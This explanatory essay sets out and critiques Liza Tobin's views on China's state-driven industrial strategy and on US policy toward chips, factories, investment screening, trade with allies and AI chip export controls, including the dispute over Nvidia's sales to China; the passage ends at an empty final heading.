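# Liza Tobin's recommended US strategy on chips, export controls and AI competition with China

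## Who Liza Tobin is and why Tobin rejects the idea of fair competition with China

Liza Tobin is an American analyst of China's economic strategy and a former official of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Tobin argues that the United States cannot compete with China on fair terms and should stop making policy as though it could. Tobin wants Washington to rebuild American industry, deny China advanced chips and other support for its technological ambitions, and trade more with allies and less with China.

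The argument grew out of government work. Tobin was a CIA analyst and a senior adviser at US Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, before serving as the council's China director from 2019 to 2021 under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. From 2021 to 2025 Tobin was senior director for economy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Liza Tobin*, a profile page at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists Tobin's posts since then as managing director of Garnaut Global, senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation and adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Garnaut Global sells advice on geopolitical risk, which gives Tobin a commercial reason to want companies to worry about China. But Tobin published the core of the argument in 2022, well before taking that job.

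### AI chips, compute and chipmaking equipment

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Examples include the H20 and H200 from the American company Nvidia. AI developers need these chips because a model is a very large set of numbers. To train a model, a developer runs batches of text or images through it and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch until the results improve. The finished model also needs many calculations to produce each answer. Compute is the total processing power available for training and running models. More compute lets a developer train larger models, try more ideas and serve more users.

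The machines that make chips are one step further back in the supply chain. The most advanced ones come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A country that can't buy AI chips can try to make its own, but if it can't buy the machines either, it has to learn to build them first.

### Brute force economics

In *China's Brute Force Economics*, Tobin (2022) uses the term "brute force" for the mix of subsidies, market barriers, coercion and theft with which Beijing helps chosen firms dominate strategic industries. Officials at the National Security Council had found the usual economic terms, such as "market failure" and "trade distortions," inadequate for describing what they were dealing with. Tobin credits Erik Britton of Fathom Consulting with the term and uses it to emphasize the force, ruthlessness and scale of Beijing's approach.

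Tobin uses "force" to mean the Communist Party's ability to direct ministries, diplomats, intelligence services and nominally private firms toward a single aim. Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work when the state requires it. A foreign company bidding against Huawei, the telecoms-equipment maker, therefore competes with the Chinese state as well. Tobin cites an estimate that Huawei received $75 billion in state support.

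Ruthlessness is indifference to the harm the policy does to other countries. Tobin's example is AMSC, an American maker of wind-turbine technology. The Chinese manufacturer Sinovel stole AMSC's technology instead of paying the agreed price, and AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, half its workforce, along with $1 billion in shareholder equity. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, about seven years after the conspiracy began. China's wind-turbine exports rose from $2.9 billion in 2017 to $7.2 billion in 2021.

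Tobin considers China an outlier because of its scale. Many countries subsidize their firms, and China is not the first to steal industrial secrets, but Beijing governs the world's second-largest economy and can keep foreign companies away from 1.4 billion consumers while Chinese companies sell abroad. In 2022, forecasters expected the Chinese app TikTok to take nearly $6 billion in US advertising revenue while China was blocking Meta, the owner of Facebook, from the Chinese market.

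Tobin thinks Beijing can't be persuaded to compete fairly, partly because years of trade talks and World Trade Organization cases changed so little, and partly because Beijing's approach predates Xi Jinping's rule. A 2006 science and technology plan already called on China to "leapfrog" in priority fields. Tobin expects the approach to outlast Xi as well.

Economists favor open trade because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries both gain when each makes the goods it gives up the least to produce, even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose a Chinese factory needs one hour to make a solar panel and two to make a turbine part, and an American factory needs three hours for either. China is faster at both, but it gives up two panels for each turbine part it makes, while America gives up only one. If America sells parts to China for one and a half panels each,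 both countries end up with more than they could make alone.

Absolute advantage means being the more efficient producer, as China is of both goods in the example. Tobin claims that Beijing pursues absolute advantage in strategic industries, so it won't leave turbine parts to the Americans and will subsidize those too until the American factory closes.

That alone does not make trade zero-sum, a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A foreign subsidy also benefits whoever buys the goods, and the textbook advice is to buy them and move the workers into other industries. Tobin therefore needs two further claims, and makes both. The first is that a lost industry takes skills and innovation with it, so the factory doesn't simply reopen later. Tobin cites research showing that US industries matching the targets of China's five-year plans had fewer new firms and lower output, employment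 and earnings, though this is a correlation. The second is that dependence gives Beijing leverage. China has threatened several times to cut off America's supply of rare earths, which go into the F-35 fighter. Because market share and leverage are zero-sum but the benefits of cheap goods are not, the conclusion holds best for industries whose loss would be dangerous. Tobin does limit it to strategic sectors.

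### Solar panels, and the step to chips

Solar power is Tobin's clearest example. American researchers invented the technology and American firms first sold it. Chinese planners made it a priority in 2006, and China's industry grew with the help of foreign technology, state money and rules that favored domestic firms. China's share of global solar cell production rose from 7 percent in 2005 to more than 80 percent, and its output reached more than twice what the country needed. Prices fell, Chinese firms dumped the surplus abroad, and American and European producers cut jobs and then closed.

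Tobin relies on Hart (2020), *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, for the damage to innovation. David Hart found that by driving prices far down, the subsidized surge undermined rival solar technologies that might have turned out better. But Hart also saw a benefit that Tobin does not mention. In the think tank ITIF's announcement of the study (2020), Hart called the surge "a gift that accelerated global adoption" during the 2010s.

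Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, gave a longer history of the solar industry at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), where Tobin testified on the same panel. The commission advises Congress, and Made in China 2025 is Beijing's 2015 plan setting targets for ten advanced industries. In Chan's account, Germany and other countries began subsidizing solar power in the 1990s, and toolmakers in Germany, Japan and the United States began selling complete "turnkey" production lines, with technical teams to support them. Chinese firms such as Yingli and Suntech took advantage of this with help from their local governments. After 2008 the European subsidies shrank, and American and European tariffs followed. Beijing then kept the industry going with state bank loans and by building an enormous amount of solar power at home. Tobin is right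 to list foreign technology among the causes, but by Chan's account foreign companies were selling much of it.

The victory has also been expensive. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* explains that local governments kept offering land, tax breaks and finance until the industry had far more capacity than it could use. Panel prices fell by half in 2023 and by another quarter in 2024. Tobin could answer that the aim all along was market share rather than profit. That may well be true, but it makes solar a weak argument for the method inside China.

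Tobin expects the pattern to repeat. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 names AI and semiconductors among its priorities. Tobin already sees the same combination of state money, theft of designs, recruitment of foreign-trained engineers and favors for domestic firms in semiconductors. Tobin concedes that the complexity of chipmaking has slowed China down, but cites an industry projection that China could lead the world in chip manufacturing by volume within ten years. Volume is a weak measure here because it counts simple chips together with the advanced ones that AI needs.

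### Factories, AI and the $248 billion

By February 2025 Tobin had shifted the emphasis of the argument from unfair tactics to industrial capacity. Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, began with China's share of world manufacturing output, which rose from about 9 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2020. The American share in 2020 was 12 percent, Japan's 6 and Germany's 4. The numbers come from the economist Richard Baldwin and measure gross output, the full value of what leaves each factory, so a component counts once when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished product. In a later update, *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, Baldwin found that China still held that position but was rising more slowly.

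Tobin thinks AI makes this share more important. Software that designs parts, guides robots and tunes production lines is most useful to a country that has many of them, and factory workers keep finding better ways to do things. Tobin asked the commissioners to picture someone with no coding background designing a specialized drone part on a tablet and getting it into production within days. China is better placed to use such tools. A 2016 plan set a target of 150,000 industrial robots a year; Chinese factories made 237,000 in 2020 and 363,000 in 2021. Only 12 percent of American factories use advanced robotics. A country could therefore lead in AI software and still lose the industrial revolution that the software makes possible. That conclusion is a forecast, which Tobin supported with illustrations rather than measured gains from AI in factories.

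Tobin testified to the commission that Beijing spent $248 billion on industrial policy in 2022, far more than the United States or Europe. The estimate is for 2019 and comes from *Red Ink*, a study by DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Tobin's 2022 article had said only "in a single year," so the wrong year seems to have been added later. The error matters a little because DiPippo and colleagues chose 2019 out of concern that pandemic spending would distort later figures. Their finding that China spent more than twice as much as the United States also doesn't include the $52 billion American semiconductor package, which Biden signed into law in August 2022.

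The error does not exaggerate Tobin's case, however. DiPippo and colleagues meant their figure, at least 1.73 percent of China's GDP, as a low estimate, and they left out whatever they could not quantify. The Wire China later reported that Scott Kennedy, one of the three, had changed some assumptions and arrived at roughly 4.9 percent of GDP, or $700 billion a year. For 2022 itself, ITIF (2025) cites a much narrower count from Germany's Kiel Institute, which found €35.3 billion in subsidies to a sample of 5,260 listed companies, over 99 percent of which received some. Most of the gap between €35 billion and $700 billion comes from differences in what is counted as support, especially cheap credit.

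### What Naughton and Chan told the same panel

Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California San Diego who has long studied Chinese industrial policy, agreed with Tobin that China poses an unprecedented challenge but disagreed about the causes. He told the commission that many of China's successes owe more to a strong market and an entrepreneurial culture than to industrial policy. The state helped by training people and keeping policy steady, but private entrepreneurs found most of the technological solutions. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models had startled Washington a few weeks earlier, was an independent private firm.

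Naughton described policy at its best as a tournament. The government shelters a young industry for a short time, and many firms rush in. Most of them lose money and disappear. The survivors have learned to expand quickly, and their costs keep falling as they produce more. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars all followed this pattern. Naughton put the waste in electric vehicles alone at tens of billions of dollars over a decade, and linked over-investment in industrial technology to Beijing's failure to resolve its housing crisis or repair its public finances. Naughton also said that Chinese exports of electric cars did not grow in 2024 because other countries weren't taking the surplus.

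Tobin had granted part of this in 2022, writing that China's gains in market share came "partially" from textbook causes: the release of private enterprise after decades of near-isolation, heavy investment in manufacturing infrastructure, and the country's size. Tobin also accepted that massive spending on industrial policy had "led to waste" whose long-term effects would take time to show. In 2025 Tobin compared China to a big kid in a schoolyard who really is strong but also cheats. So both witnesses see a mixture of strength and cheating, but they disagree about the proportions. Tobin's case studies can't settle that disagreement, because nearly all of them cover industries that China won, such as solar, ships, batteries, telecoms equipment, wind turbines and border scanners, and so they don't show how often China's method fails.

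Chan described some failures and reached a conclusion closer to Tobin's. For decades Beijing made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese partners, and critics in China judged the policy a failure because it enriched the foreigners without producing strong Chinese brands. Beijing changed course and backed electric vehicles, which together with hybrids now make up more than half of new car sales in China. Chan said this trial and error is wasteful, but the government persists and considers the overall progress worth the losses. In a growing number of industries, foreign rivals must compete intensively or give up the market. If Chan is right, the waste that Naughton describes burdens China's own citizens but does little to protect anyone else.

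The analogy with solar is weakest for chips. A solar company could once order a whole production line and a team to support it. Naughton explained that a modern chip plant needs an extraordinary range of equipment installed at the same time, very precise coordination, and know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work. Small firms can't enter by the hundred and compete, so the state and companies it sponsors have to build the industry, and China has repeatedly failed to create large new champions that way. This counts against Tobin's expectation that semiconductors will follow the same path as solar panels. But it doesn't justify selling China the machines, because withholding foreign equipment and experience ought to hurt an industry that depends so heavily on them. When a commissioner asked each witness at the end of the session to rate export controls on key technologies, Tobin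 called them essential, Chan said "absolutely critical," and Naughton agreed.

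## The program: industry and talent at home, investment screening, and trade with allies

Besides export controls, Tobin's recommendations cover American factories and workers, inbound and outbound investment, and the trading system. She first assembled these proposals in 2022 as "selective disentanglement," a strategy of gradually cutting the ties with China that most endanger security and competitiveness while deepening ties with allies. The strategy had three parts: build on American strengths that China can't easily match, deny support to China's technological ambitions, and rely less on China and more on friends.

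By February 2025 the prongs had become Promote, Pushback and Pooling, with the same outline but different contents. In 2022 Tobin stressed universities, immigration and finance, and saw no need to "out-China China." In 2025 Promote was mostly about factories, where China is strongest. The trade proposals had grown from small groups of countries into an alternative to the World Trade Organization. The 2022 article recommended a gradual shift, but by 2025 Tobin treated decoupling from China as already under way and a chance to rebuild American industry.

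### Three tests for refusing China support

The 2022 article recommends withholding material support from China if that support would speed up China's military modernization, enable repression, or weaken the long-term competitiveness of American and allied high-tech industries.

Tobin saw growing agreement on the first two tests. Hardly anyone in national security circles wants American know-how in Chinese hypersonic weapons, and some American firms stopped supplying technology when they learned that the authorities were using it for surveillance in Xinjiang. Winning support for the competitiveness test takes more persuasion, because it means holding back a commercial rival even when neither the military nor the police will use the product. In 2025 Tobin attributed the reluctance to an American habit of respecting worthy competitors, which makes officials wary of anything that looks like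 slowing China down. The habit was already weakening in September 2022. In a speech that month, which Tobin quotes, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

Competitiveness is also the hardest of the three to judge. An official can look for a military customer, but almost any sale of advanced goods helps some Chinese competitor. Refusing the sale can also weaken the industry it is meant to protect, because the American seller loses money that it could have spent on research. The test has no rule for weighing these effects against each other.

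### Chips, factories and workers

Tobin's first request in 2025 was to finish carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that provided $52 billion for semiconductors, including $11 billion for research. The subsidies had drawn nearly $450 billion of private investment, by Tobin's account, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The $450 billion figure comes from the Commerce Department, which hands out the subsidies, and it doesn't show how much the companies would have invested without them. Tobin also wanted research money to go to "post-silicon computing," machines that don't depend on packing ever smaller transistors onto silicon.

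Tobin considered chips "just the start" and proposed a national plan in which limited public support would attract private lending and investment for factory automation. Small and medium-sized firms make up 98 percent of American manufacturers, and many struggle to finance new equipment, which helps explain why only 12 percent of factories use advanced robotics.

Tobin counted 600,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs and cited a projection of 2.1 million by 2030. She recommended faster automation, much more training, and easier immigration for skilled workers. The vacancy figure somewhat overstates the shortage, since normal turnover always leaves some jobs open. Automation would also eliminate some vacancies but increase demand for technicians, so training matters more than the figure suggests.

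The government committed most of the factory money before Donald Trump returned to office. By January 2025 it had awarded over $33 billion of some $36 billion in proposed incentives, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS and Science Act* page. Trump kept the law but changed the terms. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reported for The Hill that the government took 10 percent of Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in subsidies, and later a $150 million stake in xLight, a laser startup. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the foundation of the law, objected that Congress never meant it to make the government a major shareholder. The stakes may earn taxpayers a return, but they also make the government part-owner of a company whose exports it licenses.

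The newer money is going roughly where Tobin wanted. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million in research funding, taking a minority stake in each. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026), GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to put optical links beside AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory. Extropic could receive up to $75 million for chips that use natural heat fluctuations to solve probabilistic problems with a fraction of the usual energy. In November the department finalized an award of up to $38 million to the quantum-computing company Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

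Elsewhere the administration has worked against the same goals. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026) covers an April hearing at which Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat, condemned the administration for laying off dozens of CHIPS employees and halting research at the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Biden's Commerce Department had awarded the center up to $6.3 billion four days before leaving office. An industry lobbyist warned that a tax credit for chip factories was due to expire at the end of 2026. Washington was also taxing imported equipment for the factories it subsidized, and Intel's witness asked for tariff exemptions, especially for specialized machines that nobody in the United States makes.

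Immigration policy has moved away from Tobin's advice. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. A small manufacturer trying to install its first robots probably can't pay that, though a large chipmaker may be able to for a few engineers.

The usual objection to this program is its cost. ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod*, a discussion among defense and policy analysts, compares the spending to insurance, because taxpayers would be funding spare factories and trained staff for a war that might never happen. Voters in democracies rarely welcome that expense. Tobin answers that public money brings in private money and that a lost industry is very hard to rebuild. This is persuasive for a few industries, but Tobin's list includes chips, robotics, biotechnology and communications networks, and the testimony did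 not estimate the total cost.

Cytera (2026) proposes a cheaper version in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*. Cytera argues that the United States will never be self-sufficient in chips and should pay only for bottlenecks, such as memory and the packaging that joins several chips together, while relying on allies for the rest. Cytera welcomes the July awards partly because they avoid permanent state ownership, though that depends on the government eventually selling its shares. Paying only for bottlenecks fits Tobin's limited tolerance for China's methods better than a general industrial revival would, but it needs allies willing to supply what America doesn't make.

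### Screening investment in both directions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American firms. Tobin wants the committee to track China's industrial plans as Beijing publishes them, because the plans show which technologies Chinese buyers will seek.

Biotechnology is Tobin's main example. In 2013 the Chinese genomics company BGI bought Complete Genomics, a California firm with the world's fastest and most cost-effective gene-mapping technology, despite security concerns raised during the committee's review. BGI later became the world's largest genetic research organization. In 2020 the United States blacklisted two of its subsidiaries over abuses in Xinjiang. Tobin cites a Fathom Consulting analysis, which found that blocking Chinese acquisitions would be unlikely to affect the American economy as a whole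 but might slow China's technological progress.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued in the same journal that fears about China's access to American biomedical data overlook how hard such data is to use. Tobin replied that Beijing's record and intentions are worrying whether or not it can use the data. This reply is weak because data that Beijing can't use does little harm. The Complete Genomics case is stronger because BGI acquired a working technology.

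Tobin reasons that when Americans invest in China, the know-how they bring often matters more than the money. An investor can bring management advice, technical contacts and introductions to customers. American firms took part in 58 investment deals in China's semiconductor industry from 2017 through 2020. In 2022 Tobin therefore asked for a body with the power to review, and if necessary restrict, transfers of expertise and technology as well as capital. In 2025 Tobin asked that inbound and outbound investment rules cover fields such as biotechnology and humanoid robots, to keep up with China's strategy.

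Washington has come closest to Tobin's program on outbound investment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the rules began with an order Biden issued in August 2023. They covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and took effect in January 2025. In December 2025 Congress put the system into law for seven years and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Treasury bans some investments and requires notice of others, but it does not conduct the case-by-case review Tobin had wanted.

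Treasury says it focuses on investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits." Tobin makes the same point about know-how. The rules therefore exempt purchases of publicly traded shares. A pension fund that buys a Chinese chipmaker's stock transfers no know-how, although its money may still help the company. The Congressional Research Service asks whether such exemptions leave Americans financing technology with military uses.

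In October 2026 Treasury proposed going further by barring Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The proposal also adds biotechnology, but Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, notes that it does not restrict drug companies' licensing deals with China. Humanoid robots have no category of their own, though a robot maker that develops its own AI could come under the AI ban. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for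 comments, and the final rules are due by March 2027.

The competitiveness test has spread to some of the arguments for these rules. In the law, Congress cites military modernization, surveillance states and human rights abuses, which fall under Tobin's two easier tests. But John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, used the harder test of competitiveness. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he objected to American companies boosting China's biotech industry while laboratories at home "go empty."

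Business groups worry that foreign investors will replace American ones. Clete Willems (2023), a former White House trade official, told a House committee that restrictions can impose a substantial cost and work only if allies adopt similar ones, because allies can supply much of the same capital and technology. The 2025 law directs the administration to encourage other countries to adopt such rules. Until they do, the ban will have the most effect where American investors offer expertise that others lack.

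### Making companies prove their case

Normally the government has to find a reason to block a transaction. Under a rebuttable presumption, the transaction is treated as harmful unless the company proves that it isn't. Tobin takes the idea from the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, under which American customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor unless the importer shows otherwise.

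In 2022 Tobin proposed the same principle for Americans who want to transfer technology to China or cooperate with Chinese partners. An American company would have to give satisfactory evidence that the deal wouldn't harm national security or competitiveness. A practical argument for this is that Beijing deliberately shares technology between civilian firms and the military, and the company is usually better placed than a government official to find out who its customer is. The outbound investment rules are less strict, since an investor's duties depend on what the investor knows about the transaction.

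The 2025 testimony added a "presumption of subsidy." Chinese firms in strategic sectors would have to show that they operate without state support before they could sell to America at lower tariffs or on other easier terms. Hardly any could, since nearly all the listed companies in the Kiel Institute's count had received some subsidy. Unless the rule allowed for small amounts of support, it would be a standing barrier to nearly every Chinese firm in these sectors. Tobin might accept that result, but an explicit barrier would then be simpler.

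Tobin favors closing some markets to China outright. Congress shut China out of the American space industry in 2011, and American companies now lead in commercial launches. SpaceX's success surely owes more to its rockets than to the ban, though the ban may have helped. Congress has since applied the approach to biotechnology. Davis Polk's *U.S. updates outbound investment rule, adopts BIOSECURE Act* (2025) describes a ban on federal contractors using certain Chinese equipment.

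### Trading with allies

In 2022 Tobin suggested starting with small groups of countries that share a concern about one industry. Each group would keep Chinese companies out of its members' markets unless the companies met strict conditions, and more countries could join later. One example was an arrangement with the European Union to put high tariffs on goods made with heavy carbon emissions and lower tariffs on cleaner goods. Because Chinese manufacturing emits more carbon, the tariffs would effectively exclude many Chinese goods without naming China.

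The 2025 version was a dual-track system for world trade: "free trade for free people, managed trade for autocracies." Trusted partners would get preferential treatment, and strategic rivals would face strict limits on trade. Tobin pointed out that democracies produce more than 60 percent of the world's output, enough to outweigh the pull of China's market. But that figure includes the United States, and democracies gain leverage from their combined output only if they act together.

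Tobin called the AI Diffusion Rule a promising start. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, sorting countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries could buy up to a limit, and China and other adversaries could not buy at all. The middle tier included Poland, a NATO member. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A dual-track system would raise the same problem for every product it covered, because someone would have to decide which countries to trust.

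Trump's tariffs have done more damage to the idea. An ally that shuts out Chinese goods gives up cheap imports and risks retaliation from Beijing. In return, Tobin's plan would give it better access to American customers. Days before Tobin testified, Trump announced sweeping tariffs on Canada and Mexico as well as China. *A World Safe for Prosperity* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of CNAS, came out on the day of the testimony and called the move a "strategic misstep." It proposed agreements in which allies would align their export controls and investment restrictions while lowering trade barriers to one another in key sectors.

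Tariff threats have since brought investment pledges from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But CSIS's *America's Technology Long Game* (2026) finds traditional partners hedging against the United States by making trade and technology deals with each other and rethinking their position on China. Washington has continued to treat partners and rivals alike, and in 2026 it opened trade investigations into both over excess factory capacity. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations of Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) notes that the targets include Norway, whose top exports are oil, gas and fish, and Taiwan, whose trade surplus with China and Hong Kong is about three times its surplus with America. In their comments, Kilcrease and Gertz argued that China's excess capacity is "categorically different" and requires different remedies.

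Tobin did foresee some reluctance. In her 2022 article, she answers allies' fear of Chinese retaliation with the examples of Sweden, Australia and Lithuania, which had all stood up to it. Those cases show that a country can survive Chinese pressure, but not that it would willingly risk more. Tobin also recognized that Americans' own doubts about trade had kept the United States out of large agreements with Pacific and European countries. Those doubts now look like the bigger obstacle. Balbontin and Ezell (2026), in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6*, propose a bloc much like Tobin's, with joint limits on Chinese imports and shared export controls. In return, members would get "radical free trade among partners," but no recent American administration has offered anything like that.

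Cooperation has gone further on supply chains. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries, including Japan and South Korea, that work together on the materials and technology behind AI. Two months later Vice President JD Vance addressed ministers from more than 50 countries at the first Critical Minerals Ministerial, which Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a bid to break China's monopoly over rare earths. Vance proposed a preferential trading zone with minimum prices, so that Chinese producers couldn't bankrupt new mines by flooding the market. His proposal is close to the industry-by-industry bloc that Tobin recommended in 2022. Such a bloc is easier to form for critical minerals than for most industries, because China's threats to cut off rare earths have already given other countries a reason to pay more for them.

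## Chip export controls, from October 2022 to the fight over Nvidia's sales

Washington adopted many of Tobin's chip recommendations before she published them. On October 7, 2022, two months before her article on brute force economics, the Commerce Department sharply restricted the technology China could buy to develop AI. Tobin had left the National Security Council in 2021 and judged the controls from outside.

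### What the October 2022 controls restricted

The controls covered high-performance chips, the machines for making them, and help given to Chinese chipmakers by US persons, meaning Americans and American companies. Anyone who wanted to sell the chips to China needed a license, which officials would deny by default.

The controls also covered goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in America but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from America would have missed many of them. The first Trump administration ran into this problem in 2019, when it blacklisted Huawei and suppliers replied that their goods had not been shipped from America. According to The Wire China, officials then turned to an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made anywhere with American inputs or know-how. Biden's officials used it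 against China as a whole.

The aim of the controls also changed. Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, which let China buy better chips whenever America's best improved. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead ended that policy. If the performance limit stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between the best chip in the world and the best chip China may buy widens every year.

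Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, modified versions of its flagship chips that stayed within the limit. Commerce banned both in October 2023 and extended the rules to the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 it further restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia's sales in China still almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, although China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

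In 2022 Tobin called the controls the Biden administration's strongest action on China to date. She expected them to slow China's progress in semiconductors, high-performance computing and AI if the government implemented them robustly, and she wanted further action in fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology. Sullivan had promised a "small yard" with a "high fence," meaning tight controls on a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have since expanded to cover large parts of the chip and computing industry. This expansion was always likely, because it's hard to keep the largest possible lead in a technology that nearly every industry uses while restricting only a few products.

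### "A speed bump, not a moat"

By February 2025, Tobin called export controls essential but "a speed bump, not a moat." They give America time to rebuild its own industry, so they are worth much less if it doesn't. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

Tobin recommended that Commerce update the rules regularly, since Nvidia had been able to sell the H800 legally until the 2023 revision. She wanted the agencies that enforce the rules to have more resources, and AI systems that help staff spot suspicious trade. She also proposed working with industry on technical ways to stop smuggling, and creating a whistleblower program like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants a share of the penalties collected.

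In 2025 enforcement mostly got weaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff, according to The Wire China, although a proposed budget would raise its funding by 59 percent. The administration also closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design the controls. Tobin told the magazine that the council's role as a balanced adviser was "either inoperative or, at best, really starved."

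Tobin also prefers rules that cover all of China to blacklists, because a listed company can buy through another firm that isn't on the list. She would build on the joint equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2023, both governments agreed to follow Washington, but their rules stayed looser than the American ones, and the three disagreed over whether their nationals could keep servicing machines in China. Without that service, Chinese factories have much more trouble using the equipment they already own.

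Tobin took DeepSeek's recent success as support for the controls. DeepSeek had caught up with the help of American chips, some of which Washington restricted only in October 2023, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said the company's problem was chip bans, not money. Tobin expected the restrictions to have more effect over time, which is plausible because the chips China has already bought keep working for years and the shortage gets worse as they age. Liang's complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but they didn't stop the company from coming close to the American leaders with fewer chips.

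### The case for selling

The main alternative to Tobin's policy is to sell China good chips, though not America's best, so that Chinese developers stay reliant on US technology and Chinese chipmakers grow more slowly. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack."

The argument is stronger than the word "addicted" suggests. Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Switching to Huawei means rewriting and testing a lot of code, so a company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to switch. A ban forces Chinese developers to do so. Huawei then gets a captive market, money for its next chip, and thousands of engineers who find the faults in its software. Once its products are good enough, Huawei can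 sell them abroad, while Nvidia has lost revenue it could have spent on research. In the worst case, the ban gives America a lead of a few years but helps fund its strongest competitor.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued directly to Trump for allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that Biden's controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return." David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, criticized the assumption behind the Biden rules that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Nvidia has a financial interest, but Michael Horowitz, a Biden defense official who worked on the AI Diffusion Rule, also accepted that restrictions could create gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill.

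### What Pottinger and Tobin answered

In April 2025, Trump banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but he lifted the ban that summer. In return, Nvidia and its rival AMD were to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Tobin and Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, attacked the decision in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), published in The Free Press.

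Pottinger and Tobin cite the precedent of Nortel and Lucent, two North American telecoms-equipment makers that bet heavily on China. Huawei and other Chinese firms absorbed their expertise, displaced them in China and then beat them worldwide. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Nortel also suffered from the telecoms crash and an accounting scandal, and selling a finished chip gives away less know-how than years of working with local partners. A Chinese engineer can study an H20 closely and still be unable to manufacture one. But Chinese developers can use the chip to train AI models from the day it arrives, and AI was Pottinger and Tobin's main concern.

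Their better argument is that Beijing already plans to replace American chips, so it will buy them and keep working on its own. China has pursued technological self-reliance since the founding of the People's Republic, and it produced its first transistor in 1956. Tobin told The Wire China that America had given China "a bridge between their short term constraints and the long term goal." Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, similarly argues in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that selling American technology to China lays a foundation for a Chinese version, and that American companies can find plenty of customers elsewhere.

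Pottinger and Tobin also cited procurement records, reviewed by Business Insider, that showed the Chinese military trying to buy Nvidia chips for weapons, including robotic dogs. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, replied to arguments like this that the military would use AI whether or not Washington allowed H20 sales, and that the controls are really about economic competition. Ball is probably right about small orders, which smugglers can fill. Military demand is a good reason to check buyers carefully, but a weaker reason to refuse commercial companies hundreds of thousands of chips.

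The article's least careful claim is that the H20 was instrumental in DeepSeek's breakthrough. Tobin's testimony had instead stressed chips that Washington restricted in October 2023. Those included the H800 but not the H20, which remained legal until April 2025.

Pottinger and Tobin ended by demanding that Trump immediately halt all H20 sales, block chips based on Nvidia's newer Blackwell design and any future chips made for China, and keep closing loopholes that let China "make, buy, or access" advanced AI chips.

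### Tobin's three tests and an H200

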